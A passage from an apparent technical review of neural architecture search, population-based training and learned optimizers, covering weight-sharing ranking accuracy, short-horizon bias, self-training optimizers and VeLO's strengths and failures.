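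The warning signal can also reject good architectures. In *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, Chu and Zhang (2020) added zero-mean random noise to the output of skip connections, which makes the connections less useful as a training aid. They ran the search with seven random seeds and let it continue past where the curvature rule would have stopped it. The eigenvalues kept rising, as they do in ordinary DARTS, yet the resulting networks averaged 97.35 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison of three networks from different methods, the most accurate (97.42 per cent) had the largest eigenvalue, 0.45, and the least accurate (96.96 per cent) had an eigenvalue of 0.34.

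Chu and Zhang accept that the rule helps eliminate bad architectures, but object that λ describes the curvature at a single point, while the final step moves far from it. Their runs show that high curvature is not enough to cause a collapse, so a threshold that works for one version of a search may raise false alarms in another. The runs don't refute the rule for plain DARTS, because the added noise had already dealt with the skip connections. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) reports that many recent variants of DARTS still focus on the collapse or on the gap between the mixture and the final architecture.

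### How well shared weights rank architectures

Even without skip connections or mixtures, shared weights rank architectures unreliably. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied 64 architectures built from pooling and three kinds of convolution. To find the true ranking, they trained each architecture from scratch ten times and averaged the results. They then trained one set of shared weights for 200 epochs, using one randomly chosen architecture for each batch of images, and ranked all 64 with those weights.

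The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking from shared weights had an average tau of 0.46 to 0.51 with the true ranking, depending on how the researchers varied the runs, so about three-quarters of pairs were in the right order. Training every architecture separately once gave a tau of 0.80, with nine pairs in ten in the right order. The architecture that the shared weights ranked first was on average between 15th and 19th in the true ranking, which is better than a random pick (32nd or 33rd) but far from the top.

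The ranking also depended on when the search stopped. Over the last ten epochs of one run, tau moved between 0.1 and 0.7, so the share of correctly ordered pairs varied from 55 to 85 per cent. This happened because each batch improves the filters for one architecture and may spoil them for others. At the end of training, one extra batch for any architecture could make it the top scorer.

Larger searches show weak correlations too. *DSNAS* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy under shared weights with accuracy after retraining for a weight-sharing method called Single Path One-Shot. Tau was 0.33 among the top architectures of one search and −0.07 among the winners of searches with different random seeds. For the winners of another method, ProxylessNAS, it was −0.33. These top architectures probably have similar true accuracies, so tau would be low even if accuracy under shared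 weights were a fairly good score, but a search still has to choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues raised tau with little extra computation by giving each architecture its own copy of the shared weights and training it a little further. Starting from epoch 100, ten batches per architecture raised tau to 0.6. Starting from epoch 200, about five batches raised it to nearly 0.8, roughly the level reached with one full training run per architecture. Search spaces often contain more than ten billion architectures, far too many for even five batches each, so a search would first have to use the shared weights to reduce the number of candidates. The shared weights are better suited to that task, because they usually ranked poor architectures low even when they did not distinguish between good ones.

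## Population-based training: tuning while the model trains

Unlike DARTS, population-based training (PBT) keeps the weights it trains during the search. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks in parallel, let weak ones copy strong ones at intervals, and slightly changed the copied hyperparameters each time. Hyperparameters are mostly numerical settings, such as the learning rate. The search takes about as long as one training run but needs enough hardware to train every network at once. PBT's main weakness is that it must judge hyperparameters long before training ends.

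### Copying and perturbing

Each member of the population has its own weights and settings. It trains for a fixed number of steps and then compares its score with the others'. In the simplest version, a member in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top fifth. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training. The score doesn't have to be differentiable or match the training loss, so PBT can select directly for translation quality or games won.

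Suppose four members tune only the learning rate, and after each round the worst copies the best.

| Member | Rate, round 1 | Accuracy (%) | Rate, round 2 | Accuracy (%) | Rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 52 | 0.100 | 57 | 0.048 (copies D) |
| B | 0.050 | 61 | 0.050 | 66 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.020 | 58 | 0.020 | 64 | 0.020 |
| D | 0.010 | 49 | 0.040 (copies B) | 68 | 0.040 |

After round 1, D copies B's weights and multiplies B's rate by 0.8. D starts round 2 at about 61 per cent accuracy instead of 49 and finishes the round in first place. A then copies D and multiplies the rate by 1.2. A's new weights have trained at 0.050 and then 0.040, and will continue at 0.048. PBT therefore produces a schedule of settings instead of a single best value. Three of the four members now descend from B.

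### Results in games, translation and image generation

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three kinds of task. One was games, where agents used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to collect more reward.

| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 3D levels (% of human score) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games (% of human score) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
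| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games (% of human score) | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The game results without PBT come from random search with the same number of members, so PBT had no computing advantage. For translation, the baseline was a schedule that people had tuned heavily. PBT's lead in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, shrank from 0.52 points on the validation text used for selection to 0.35 on the test text, as selection bias would predict. For image generation, the measure was the Inception score, which uses a classifier to rate images. The researchers selected with one classifier and reported results from another to avoid fitting the final measure.

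Copying weights and tuning settings worked best together. With a population of 20, full PBT beat random search on all four DeepMind Lab levels. Tuning the settings without copying weights did worse than random search on three levels, and copying weights without changing the settings did worse on two.

### Capture the Flag and evolved rewards

In those experiments, PBT mostly tuned how an agent learned. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019) also let PBT change what the agent learned from. The researchers trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two spend five minutes trying to carry each other's flag back to their own base.

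A win or loss comes only once in 4,500 actions, and an agent trained on that signal alone learned nothing. So the researchers listed 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and gave each agent its own reward for each event. The inner loop trained an agent to collect these internal rewards, while the outer loop selected agents by their estimated chance of winning. Weaker agents were given the weights, rewards and settings of stronger ones, and each copied reward or setting then had a small chance of changing, usually by 20 per cent. Copying depended on match results, so an agent could not spread simply by having generous internal rewards, the way Eurisko's H59 had raised its Worth by claiming credit.

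The rewards changed during training. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high. Later it fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured a flag both doubled. In a simpler test with two agents fetching flags and no opponents, agents trained on the game's default points scored 14 flags per match. Agents with the same kind of network but evolved rewards scored 23.

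After about 450,000 training games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players, on maps new to both. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level. Two professional game testers learned to beat them consistently on one fixed map by studying the agents' preferred routes, but won only 25 per cent of games on newly generated maps. Jaderberg and colleagues say PBT's limitations include its greediness and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

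### Settings that pay off too soon

The greediness is easiest to see with the learning rate. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) used PBT to tune the rate for an ImageNet classifier, with 50 members and a selection step every 2,400 training steps. A good hand-made schedule keeps the rate high until the 30th epoch and then cuts it to a tenth. PBT began cutting it almost immediately. New networks trained on the schedules PBT found reached 71.7 per cent test accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for the hand-made one.

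Wu, Ren and colleagues had already explained in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) why cutting the learning rate early looks good. Training resembles moving along a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. With a high learning rate, noise in the data throws the weights from side to side. A lower rate reduces this movement and lowers the loss at once, but it also slows progress along the floor. They called the preference for such quick gains short-horizon bias.

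A small version of their model shows the effect. In a direction with curvature h, one step of training at learning rate α changes the mean squared distance from the minimum, m, to

(1 − αh)² m + α²h²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The loss is half the sum of h × m over all directions. Let the steep direction have h = 1, σ² = 1 and m = 1, and the flat one h = 0.01, no noise and m = 100. One run cuts the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 immediately, and the other waits until step 180.

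| Step | Loss, immediate cut | Loss, late cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.436 | 0.567 |
| 180 | 0.375 | 0.513 |
| 200 | 0.361 | 0.046 |

The run with the immediate cut has the lower loss at every step up to 180, but its final loss is about eight times that of the run with the late cut. A selection step before the late cut would therefore favour the run that ends with the higher loss, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

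In a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, Wu and colleagues found that the best schedule for the whole run reached a loss of 4.25. The best fixed learning rate and momentum reached 42.19, and choosing the best values for each next step reached only 63.86. Without noise, choosing step by step did as well as the best schedule. They also tuned schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for the first 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for all 20,000. They didn't use PBT to tune these schedules, but PBT relies on the same kind of near-term score.

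### Copies of copies

Longer intervals between selections reduce the bias but leave poor members training for longer. Copying causes a separate problem, even when no setting changes. Each replacement copies only one other member, so the number of founding lines can fall but never rise. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run, and in each, all final members descended from a single initial one.

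PBT performs worst with small populations. With 10 members, it did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games. With 20 or more, it did better on all four, and the researchers recommend at least 20 to 40.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) tested copying separately from tuning in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They gave 32 agents controlling simulated bodies identical, fixed settings and let them copy only weights. In some cases, these agents still did worse than 32 agents that never copied anything. On two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying helped by spreading the weights of lucky agents, but results got worse when PBT also tuned the settings.

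Doulazmi and colleagues then compared PBT with random search over short and long runs. PBT made its selections every million steps, a conventional interval for these tasks. The last column shows their own method, which uses several intervals at once.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Several intervals, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
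| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After a billion steps, PBT trailed random search on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, a short trial would have led researchers to choose the wrong method, because PBT was well ahead at 50 million steps but gained only 48 points in the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score.

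### Better guesses and longer views

Some repairs improve how PBT chooses new settings. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) describes PB2, which replaces random perturbation with a statistical model. The model predicts how much a member's score will rise under given settings at a given time, and PB2 balances trying promising settings against trying uncertain ones. PB2 has a guarantee of sublinear regret, meaning that under the model's assumptions, its average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks towards zero. But PB2 still judges settings by near-term gains, and it also fell behind random search in Doulazmi and colleagues' long runs. Those runs used 32 members, while PB2's main advantage is with small populations.

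Dalibard and Jaderberg instead changed how members of the population are scored. Their method, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. Selection in one group uses current accuracy, as usual. Separate workers evaluate members of the other groups by copying their weights, training them with the settings of the next, greedier group, and measuring how fast they improve. This test can detect networks that score poorly now because of a high learning rate but may overtake their rivals once the rate falls. It assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher.

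On ImageNet, schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5 per cent accuracy with 50 workers and 76.0 with 22, close to the 76.6 that a hand-made schedule had already achieved. A 50-worker experiment used about 200 core-days on Google's TPU chips. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it had no public code and its description omitted key details.

Their own method waits for long-term results instead of predicting them. It splits 32 agents into four groups, which select agents every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If a slower group has a better agent, a faster group can copy its weights and settings. When the faster group has the better agent, the slower group copies only the weights, so a learning rate lowered too early cannot spread to it. The method scored highest on all five tasks at both run lengths.

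*Generational* variants restart the population during the run. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) also searches over architectures, which ordinary PBT cannot easily do because weights from one architecture do not fit another. After a restart, new networks learn to imitate the old ones (distillation). This preserves some of the earlier learning, but people have to adapt the distillation to each kind of task.

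Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, use restarts to adjust the interval between selections. Their method, IPBT, starts by selecting networks after every 1 per cent of the training budget and doubles the interval whenever progress stalls. At each restart, it shrinks the weights of half the networks to a fifth of their size and adds noise. It gives the other half new random weights. This keeps some of what the networks have learned while restoring variety.

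Chebykin and colleagues compared IPBT with five earlier variants on eight image and control tasks, using populations of only eight members. The earlier variants did best with long intervals on Humanoid and short ones on Hopper, so no single interval suited both. IPBT clearly beat all five when nobody tuned their intervals. When each earlier variant used the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times as much computing, only the generational variant scored higher than IPBT, and the difference was not statistically significant. FIRE PBT came last, probably because eight members are too few to divide into groups.

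### Language models in 2026

Researchers have since used PBT to steer learned optimizers that train themselves, and to tune language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The method makes copying rarer to protect diversity. Only members in the bottom quarter can change. Those slightly behind the leader keep their weights and try new settings, while those far behind copy another member's weights.

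Eight such learners did better on average than eight independent runs that used the same amount of computing. This held on all four test collections, which covered reasoning and tool use. Xu and colleagues also tried a deliberately poor starting configuration on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, as well as a version that copied without changing any settings.

| Enigmata test accuracy (%) | Independent runs | Copying only | Copying and new settings |
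|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned start, average | 75.40 | 77.73 | 77.59 |
| Tuned start, best on validation | 78.00 | 77.76 | 78.12 |
| Poor start, average | 40.87 | 70.07 | 76.40 |
| Poor start, best on validation | 45.86 | 70.47 | 76.74 |

With a well-tuned start, PBT improved the model with the best validation score, which is the one a user would keep, by just 0.12 points. PBT was far more valuable for protecting against bad settings, and most of that benefit came from copying. The comparison may also favour PBT slightly, because PBT could tune how randomly a model generated its test answers, while the independent runs kept this fixed.

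### What people still decide

PBT changes how a network trains, but its rules for copying and perturbing stay fixed. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues let a language-model agent make these decisions and found the results fragile and very sensitive to the prompt and the choice of agent.

People also choose the objective and the list of settings that PBT may tune. The Capture the Flag agents could change the value of each of the 13 events, but they could not add new ones or replace winning as the basis for selection. Xu and colleagues limited each setting to a range and chose the 229 validation puzzles used to determine which Enigmata learners survived.

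IPBT partly automates choosing the interval, but people still set the first interval, the rule for doubling it and the total budget. Even with the right interval, the best time to lower a high learning rate depends on the budget. The best schedule for 50 million steps may lower the rate far too early in a run of a billion steps.

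## Learned optimizers that train other learned optimizers

Population-based training tunes the settings of an update rule that people wrote. A learned optimizer replaces the rule itself with a small neural network. The network's own weights also need training, so a finished learned optimizer could in principle train its successor. A group at Google tried this in 2020. In 2021, the group had ten untrained optimizers train one another until they beat a standard hand-written rule. The group credited a positive feedback loop, but did not run the comparisons that would separate feedback from other causes.

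### A rule with weights of its own

Hand-written update rules start from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's size. The result, multiplied by a learning rate that people choose, is the step. A learned optimizer takes in similar information and puts out the step directly:

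w_{t+1} = w_t + g(∇f(w_t); φ)

Here w_t stands for the weights of the network in training after t steps, f for its loss, g for the learned optimizer and φ for the optimizer's own weights. The inner loop applies this rule T times. The outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts φ to minimize

L(φ) = average over tasks of [f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T)]

In the early 1990s, Yoshua Bengio and others trained update rules with 7 and 16 adjustable parameters. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues used a recurrent network with two layers of 20 units as the optimizer. It updates each weight separately and keeps a separate memory for each, so the same small optimizer can be applied to networks of any size. They trained it with Adam to minimize the sum of the losses from every step, because using only the final loss would leave part of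 each run without a signal for meta-training.

In one test, the optimizer had 100 steps to train a small classifier of handwritten digits. It beat Adam and three other hand-written rules, each with a tuned learning rate, and stayed ahead when the run continued to 200 steps. It also worked on a network twice as wide and on one with an extra layer. It failed when the researchers changed the function each unit applies to its input. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) point out in *Learning Gradient Descent* that the loss also rises dramatically in much longer runs.

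### Short windows and long runs

Meta-training by gradient descent requires tracing how a change in φ affects every later step of the inner loop. This takes a lot of memory and computation, so researchers usually cut the run into windows and trace effects only within each one. Andrychowicz and colleagues used windows of 20 steps. The calculation then ignores any effect a step has on the loss after its window ends. This causes truncation bias, the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues described.

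Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, isolated the effect of truncation by meta-training only Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier. The rate started at 0.001, close to the best value, and every run had 10,000 steps. Meta-training with short windows lowered the rate and made the results worse, while windows of 1,000 steps or more raised the rate and improved the results. Under severe truncation, the summed gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true gradient, so more data would not have corrected the error.

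Long windows cause a different problem, which a one-weight example shows. Let the loss be ½w², start at w = 1, and use plain gradient descent with learning rate α. Each step multiplies w by (1 − α), so the loss after T steps is ½(1 − α)^(2T), and its slope with respect to α is

−T(1 − α)^(2T−1)

At α = 1.9, this slope is 0.33 after 20 steps and less than a ten-millionth after 100. At α = 2.1, it is 823 after 20 steps and about 17 billion after 100. Longer runs make the surface flatter below α = 2 and steeper above it. A gradient from the flat side gives almost no guidance on how to change φ, while one from the steep side moves φ too far.

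The surface can also become jagged. Metz and colleagues used the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a minimum of 0 at w = 0 and a lower minimum of about −3.1 near w = 3.57. They started at w = −1.2 and varied the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. With low momentum, w settles at 0. With a little more, it reaches the lower minimum. With even more, it swings between the two before settling in one or the other. After many steps, a tiny change in momentum can therefore change the final loss by about 3.1.

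Real networks are also sensitive to small changes in learning rate. Metz and colleagues trained one for 40 steps at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed, and got drastically different networks. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) describes an even rougher surface at the border between settings that train a network and settings that fail. The best settings usually lie near this border, so meta-training moves toward settings where its gradients are least reliable.

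### Smoothing at the price of noise

One remedy is to blur the surface. Instead of L(φ), researchers minimize the average of L over random points around φ, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Evolution strategies estimate the slope of this blurred surface without tracing effects through the run. The method draws a random change ε, trains one network with φ + ε and another with φ − ε, and computes

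[L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] × ε / (2σ²)

It then averages the result over many random changes. If φ + ε gives the lower loss, the estimate moves φ towards φ + ε. The calculation needs only the two losses, and separate machines can evaluate separate pairs.

The estimate is noisy, however, because each pair of training runs gives only one difference in loss from which to estimate the gradient for every weight in φ. For an optimizer with 1,000 weights on an evenly sloping surface, the error in the estimate from one pair is about 32 times as long as the true gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 training runs.

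Evolution strategies can give less noisy gradient estimates than tracing gradients through the training run. In 2018 experiments by Metz and colleagues, the variance of the traced gradients started about 100,000 times lower than that of evolution strategies and ended about 10²⁰ times higher. The researchers combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with lower variance. Their learned optimizer, which had about 1,000 weights, trained a small image network in less wall-clock time than tuned hand-written optimizers did.

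Evolution strategies still have truncation bias when they work on short windows. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, correct this by keeping a running total of the random changes. In the third window, for example, the method multiplies the loss by ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ instead of by ε₃ alone, because the first two changes also helped produce the network's current weights and so affect the loss. This removes the truncation bias but adds noise, since the total tends to grow. After 100 windows, it is typically ten times as large as a single change.

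### Six thousand training tasks

The Google group used these methods to try to build a general-purpose optimizer. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) assembled about 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. Each was small enough to take less than a tenth of a second per step.

Their optimizer has two levels. A recurrent network for each block of weights takes in summary information, such as the training and validation losses. It passes signals to a tiny network that handles each weight and puts out two numbers, a and b. The update is

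new w = w + exp(a) × b

The number b gives the direction, and exp(a), which is always positive, scales the step. Raising a by 2.3 makes the step ten times as large, so the optimizer can produce a wide range of step sizes without large outputs.

Evolution strategies ran on 1,024 workers, each with many processor cores, and Adam updated φ. The windows were 240 to 360 steps long, and the runs were at most 10,000 steps. When progress levelled off, the researchers reviewed the evaluations by hand, picked several candidates and continued with persistent evolution strategies. They also limited every component of the gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. To their surprise, no training occurred without this limit. Training an optimizer took roughly 60,000 processor cores for a month and about 200 megawatt-hours of electricity.

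The table gives average losses, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable. Lower is better.

| Optimizer | Settings tried per task | Tasks used in meta-training | New tasks of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1 | 0.077 | 0.113 |
| Adam, tuned learning rate | 14 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Prepared list of settings | 10 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Adam, eight tuned settings | 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.061 |

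The learned optimizer needed no tuning and clearly beat Adam with a tuned learning rate. But its average loss was almost 50% higher on new tasks, where the best of ten settings from a prepared list did better. Adam with only its learning rate tuned is also a fairly weak baseline, since tuning eight settings cut Adam's loss by more than half.

Meta-training also produced behaviour that nobody had specified. On the loss ½(x − y)², every point where x equals y minimizes the loss equally. Adam goes to the nearest one, while the learned optimizer also drifts towards x = y = 0, as if large weights carried a penalty. Keeping weights small often helps a network on new data, so the drift may have arisen because meta-training used validation loss. Metz and colleagues acknowledge having no good way to find out what other tendencies an optimizer has acquired. They also mention a suggestion that learned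 optimizers could cause advanced AI to depart from its designers' aims, though they saw no immediate danger in their own work.

### A finished optimizer trains new ones

As a last test, Metz and colleagues replaced Adam in the outer loop with the finished optimizer, which then trained new optimizers from random starting weights. None of the 6,000 training tasks resembled this. Over 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers still improved about as fast as those trained by Adam, even when Adam used the learning rate that worked best over that length. The group compared the result to the first time a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, can compile itself.

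The finished optimizer made no progress until the researchers restored the hand-set limit on gradients, even though it contained a learned limit. For technical reasons, they also had to give it the training loss in the input meant for the validation loss.

When training continued past 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers got worse and the process diverged. The finished optimizer had been meta-trained on runs of at most 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suggest that longer runs are needed. The optimizer takes the step count as an input, so past 10,000 steps it received values that had never occurred in meta-training, which may have contributed to the failure. Extending the runs to 100,000 steps would make each one take ten times as long. Adam had worked throughout the original meta-training, although nobody had prepared it for a particular run length.

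The test also covered only one generation. The finished optimizer stayed fixed while it trained the new ones, and the researchers do not report trying to train a third generation with those. The new optimizers learned no faster than they did under Adam, so there was no gain to carry into a third generation.

### Ten random optimizers

The following year, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without using one that was already trained. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, they started with a population of ten optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. They used population-based training to select which optimizers to keep and which would train the others.

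| What changes | Usual meta-training | 2020 test | 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an ordinary network | Learned optimizer in training | New learned optimizer | Member of the population |
| Weights of that optimizer | Adam | Finished learned optimizer, fixed | Learned optimizer from the population |
| Choice of outer optimizer | People | People | Hand-written selection rule |

About every three hours, the system picked two optimizers at random and compared them on 100 tasks from the training distribution. It kept the weights of the better one and the outer optimizer that had been training it. An optimizer could therefore spread by training others well as well as by scoring well itself. Half the time, the system then switched to a different outer optimizer chosen at random. One time in ten, it drew a new window length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps. The experiment ran for ten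 days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. If it used the whole cluster throughout, it took about 13,700 core-years, compared with about 5,000 for the 2020 optimizer.

The optimizers began as random networks and, as expected, diverged or learned slowly at first. After some days, the best matched Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Progress then sped up, and the population eventually beat Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. Each point on these curves is an average over 100 tasks, with 10,000 training steps per task.

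Metz and colleagues describe using learned optimizers to train other learned optimizers as a positive feedback loop, in which better optimizers train themselves faster. They call their system one of the first in machine learning to accelerate its own learning by training itself.

### How strong is the case for feedback?

Some feedback almost certainly took place, because replacing bad trainers with good ones should speed up learning. A random optimizer is a very poor trainer, while the 2020 test showed that a finished one can match Adam for 10,000 steps. But this feedback explains only the improvement from random steps to roughly Adam's level. Optimizers that are better than Adam at ordinary tasks may not be better at training optimizers, and the 2020 optimizer was not. Loop gain would stay at 1 or above only if each generation improved the next by at least as much as before.

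The acceleration could also have other causes. While an optimizer diverges on most tasks, its losses provide little information about which change to φ would help. Once it becomes stable, the gradients are more informative, and progress might speed up even if Adam were doing the training. Selection adds to this by copying any successful optimizer to other members of the population.

A control run that kept the population, selection rule and computing budget but used Adam as the outer optimizer could distinguish between these explanations. If training sped up just as much in that run, feedback would not be needed to explain the curve. A test requiring less computation would continue training the same half-trained optimizer twice, once with an outer optimizer from the second day and once with one from the eighth. Metz and colleagues report neither test. They also describe only one population,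 so their results don't show how often ten random optimizers begin to improve at all.

The result against Adam is similarly limited. The 2020 optimizer, which Adam had trained, had already beaten Adam with a tuned learning rate on its training tasks, so self-training achieved something that ordinary meta-training had achieved before. The 2021 paper gives no results for held-out tasks, although the gap between familiar and new tasks had been considerable a year earlier. A gap of the same size would probably leave the population ahead of tuned Adam, but it could erase a narrow lead. The paper also doesn't show how the curve would have continued after the tenth day. It might have flattened, or diverged as the 2020 run did.

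The claim to have removed hand-designed optimizers "in any part of the process" is accurate in a narrow sense, since neither loop used Adam. But people still wrote the selection rule, set its three-hour interval, designed the optimizers' architecture and inputs, chose the tasks, and listed the allowed window lengths. The system was self-referential to the extent that the population could change the weights of its own training rule, but it could not change the criteria for judging optimizers.

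### Later attempts

The main follow-up from the same group, *VeLO* (2022), presents a much larger learned optimizer and describes the earlier ones as too unreliable to do all the meta-training. When the researchers used VeLO to train a new copy of its own design, training diverged after about 500 steps, and they concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

Others have studied the idea theoretically. *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, simple selection in a population favours systems that are better at improving, better at improving how they improve, and so on without limit. This supports the reasoning behind keeping an optimizer together with its trainer, but does not show that the conditions hold for ten large optimizers over ten days.

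Most work went back to hand-written rules in the outer loop. *GradMetaNet* (2025) uses Adam and persistent evolution strategies with windows of 50 steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues use the same window length and AdamW, a variant of Adam, in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). They argue that meta-training still favours the early part of a run, because each run starts from random weights and trains the optimizer on the opening steps again.

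Their method saves the network at the point where its loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the run diverged. Later runs often resume from there. This gives the optimizer more practice on late steps, but in their tests resuming too often made meta-training unstable. They steadied it by bringing in a hand-written optimizer as a guide:

next weights = (1 − α) × guide's result + α × learned optimizer's result

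Here α is the learned optimizer's share of each step, which rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training. At the start, the guide takes every step and the learned optimizer is only trained to imitate it. Halfway through, the next weights are the average of the two results, and by the end the learned optimizer takes every step alone. The best guide depended on the learned optimizer's design. AdamW worked best for an optimizer that treats each weight separately, and Muon, a newer hand-written rule, worked best for one that adjusts whole matrices of weights.

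## VeLO and its successors: what more compute bought

The Google group tried to make learned optimizers reliable by using far more compute. Meta-training its 2022 optimizer, VeLO (versatile learned optimizer), took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for a month. This was roughly a hundred times the compute used for the 2020 optimizer. VeLO clearly beat tuned Adam on most of the group's own tests, but it did badly on large models and long runs, and showed no consistent advantage in an independent test. In 2026, a much simpler optimizer, meta-trained for just 4.5 GPU-hours, trained larger models than VeLO could handle, but its users have to choose the step size themselves.

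### A network that sets up a smaller network

A learned optimizer computes an update for every weight at every step, so the part that handles single weights has to be tiny. For each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), VeLO has an LSTM with 512 units. Its inputs are summary information, including the size of recent gradients, whether the loss is rising or falling, and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs a step size and the weights of a small network, with two layers of four units, that computes the update for each weight in the tensor.

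In the 2020 optimizer, the upper network could only send signals to a small network whose weights never changed. VeLO's LSTM gives each tensor its own update rule without adding work per weight. *VeLO* reports that the update still takes 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent. For a language model with 540 billion weights, spread over thousands of chips, the developers estimated that this would add only about 2 per cent to each step's time, because computing the gradients takes much longer. In their experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to twice the training time.

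Meta-training used randomly generated tasks, mostly training small image and language networks. The developers estimated gradients with evolution strategies, scoring each complete training run by its final training loss. This avoids the truncation bias of short windows but takes much more compute. Adam then used the estimates to update VeLO's weights, so a hand-written optimizer still ran the outer loop.

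The developers also steered the process. After 17 days, they switched to larger tasks because VeLO had begun to overfit the small ones. When it diverged on some evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier version and doubled the batch size. Finally, they raised the maximum run length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did poorly on long runs. They call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc". They were able to do only one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs.

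### How much faster than Adam?

The developers tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that each finished within an hour on one chip. They measured its speed by how many steps Adam needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. If Adam needed 40,000, VeLO was four times faster. By this measure, VeLO was at least four times faster on about half of the tasks and over 16 times faster on more than 14 per cent of them. Adam used the best of 15 learning rates for each task, while VeLO had no tuning.

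The comparison favours VeLO in that Adam's learning rate stayed constant throughout each run. VeLO shrinks its steps towards the end, which lowers the loss sharply. Adam may therefore need many extra steps to match a loss it could have reached sooner with a falling learning rate.

An appendix gives a harder comparison on 109 tasks, against the best of several tuned optimizers, some of which lowered the learning rate during the run. VeLO's median speed-up was 2.2, compared with 1.75 for NAdamW, a variant of Adam for which the developers tried 1,000 settings per task. But on its worst 5 per cent of tasks, VeLO was at most a fiftieth as fast as the baseline, while NAdamW was at least slightly faster than the baseline on about 95 per cent.

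The developers also looked for conditions under which VeLO fails.

| Test | Result with VeLO |
|---|---|
| Image model with 650 million weights | Fell behind a hand-tuned Adam |
| Language model with 8 billion weights | Unstable, and worse at every step than an untuned hand-written optimizer with a quarter of the batch size |
| Graph network (chemistry), 200,000 steps or more | Worse than the tuned baseline, and worse than VeLO's own shorter runs |
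| Continuing a finished run | Tended to diverge slowly unless someone adjusted the step count |
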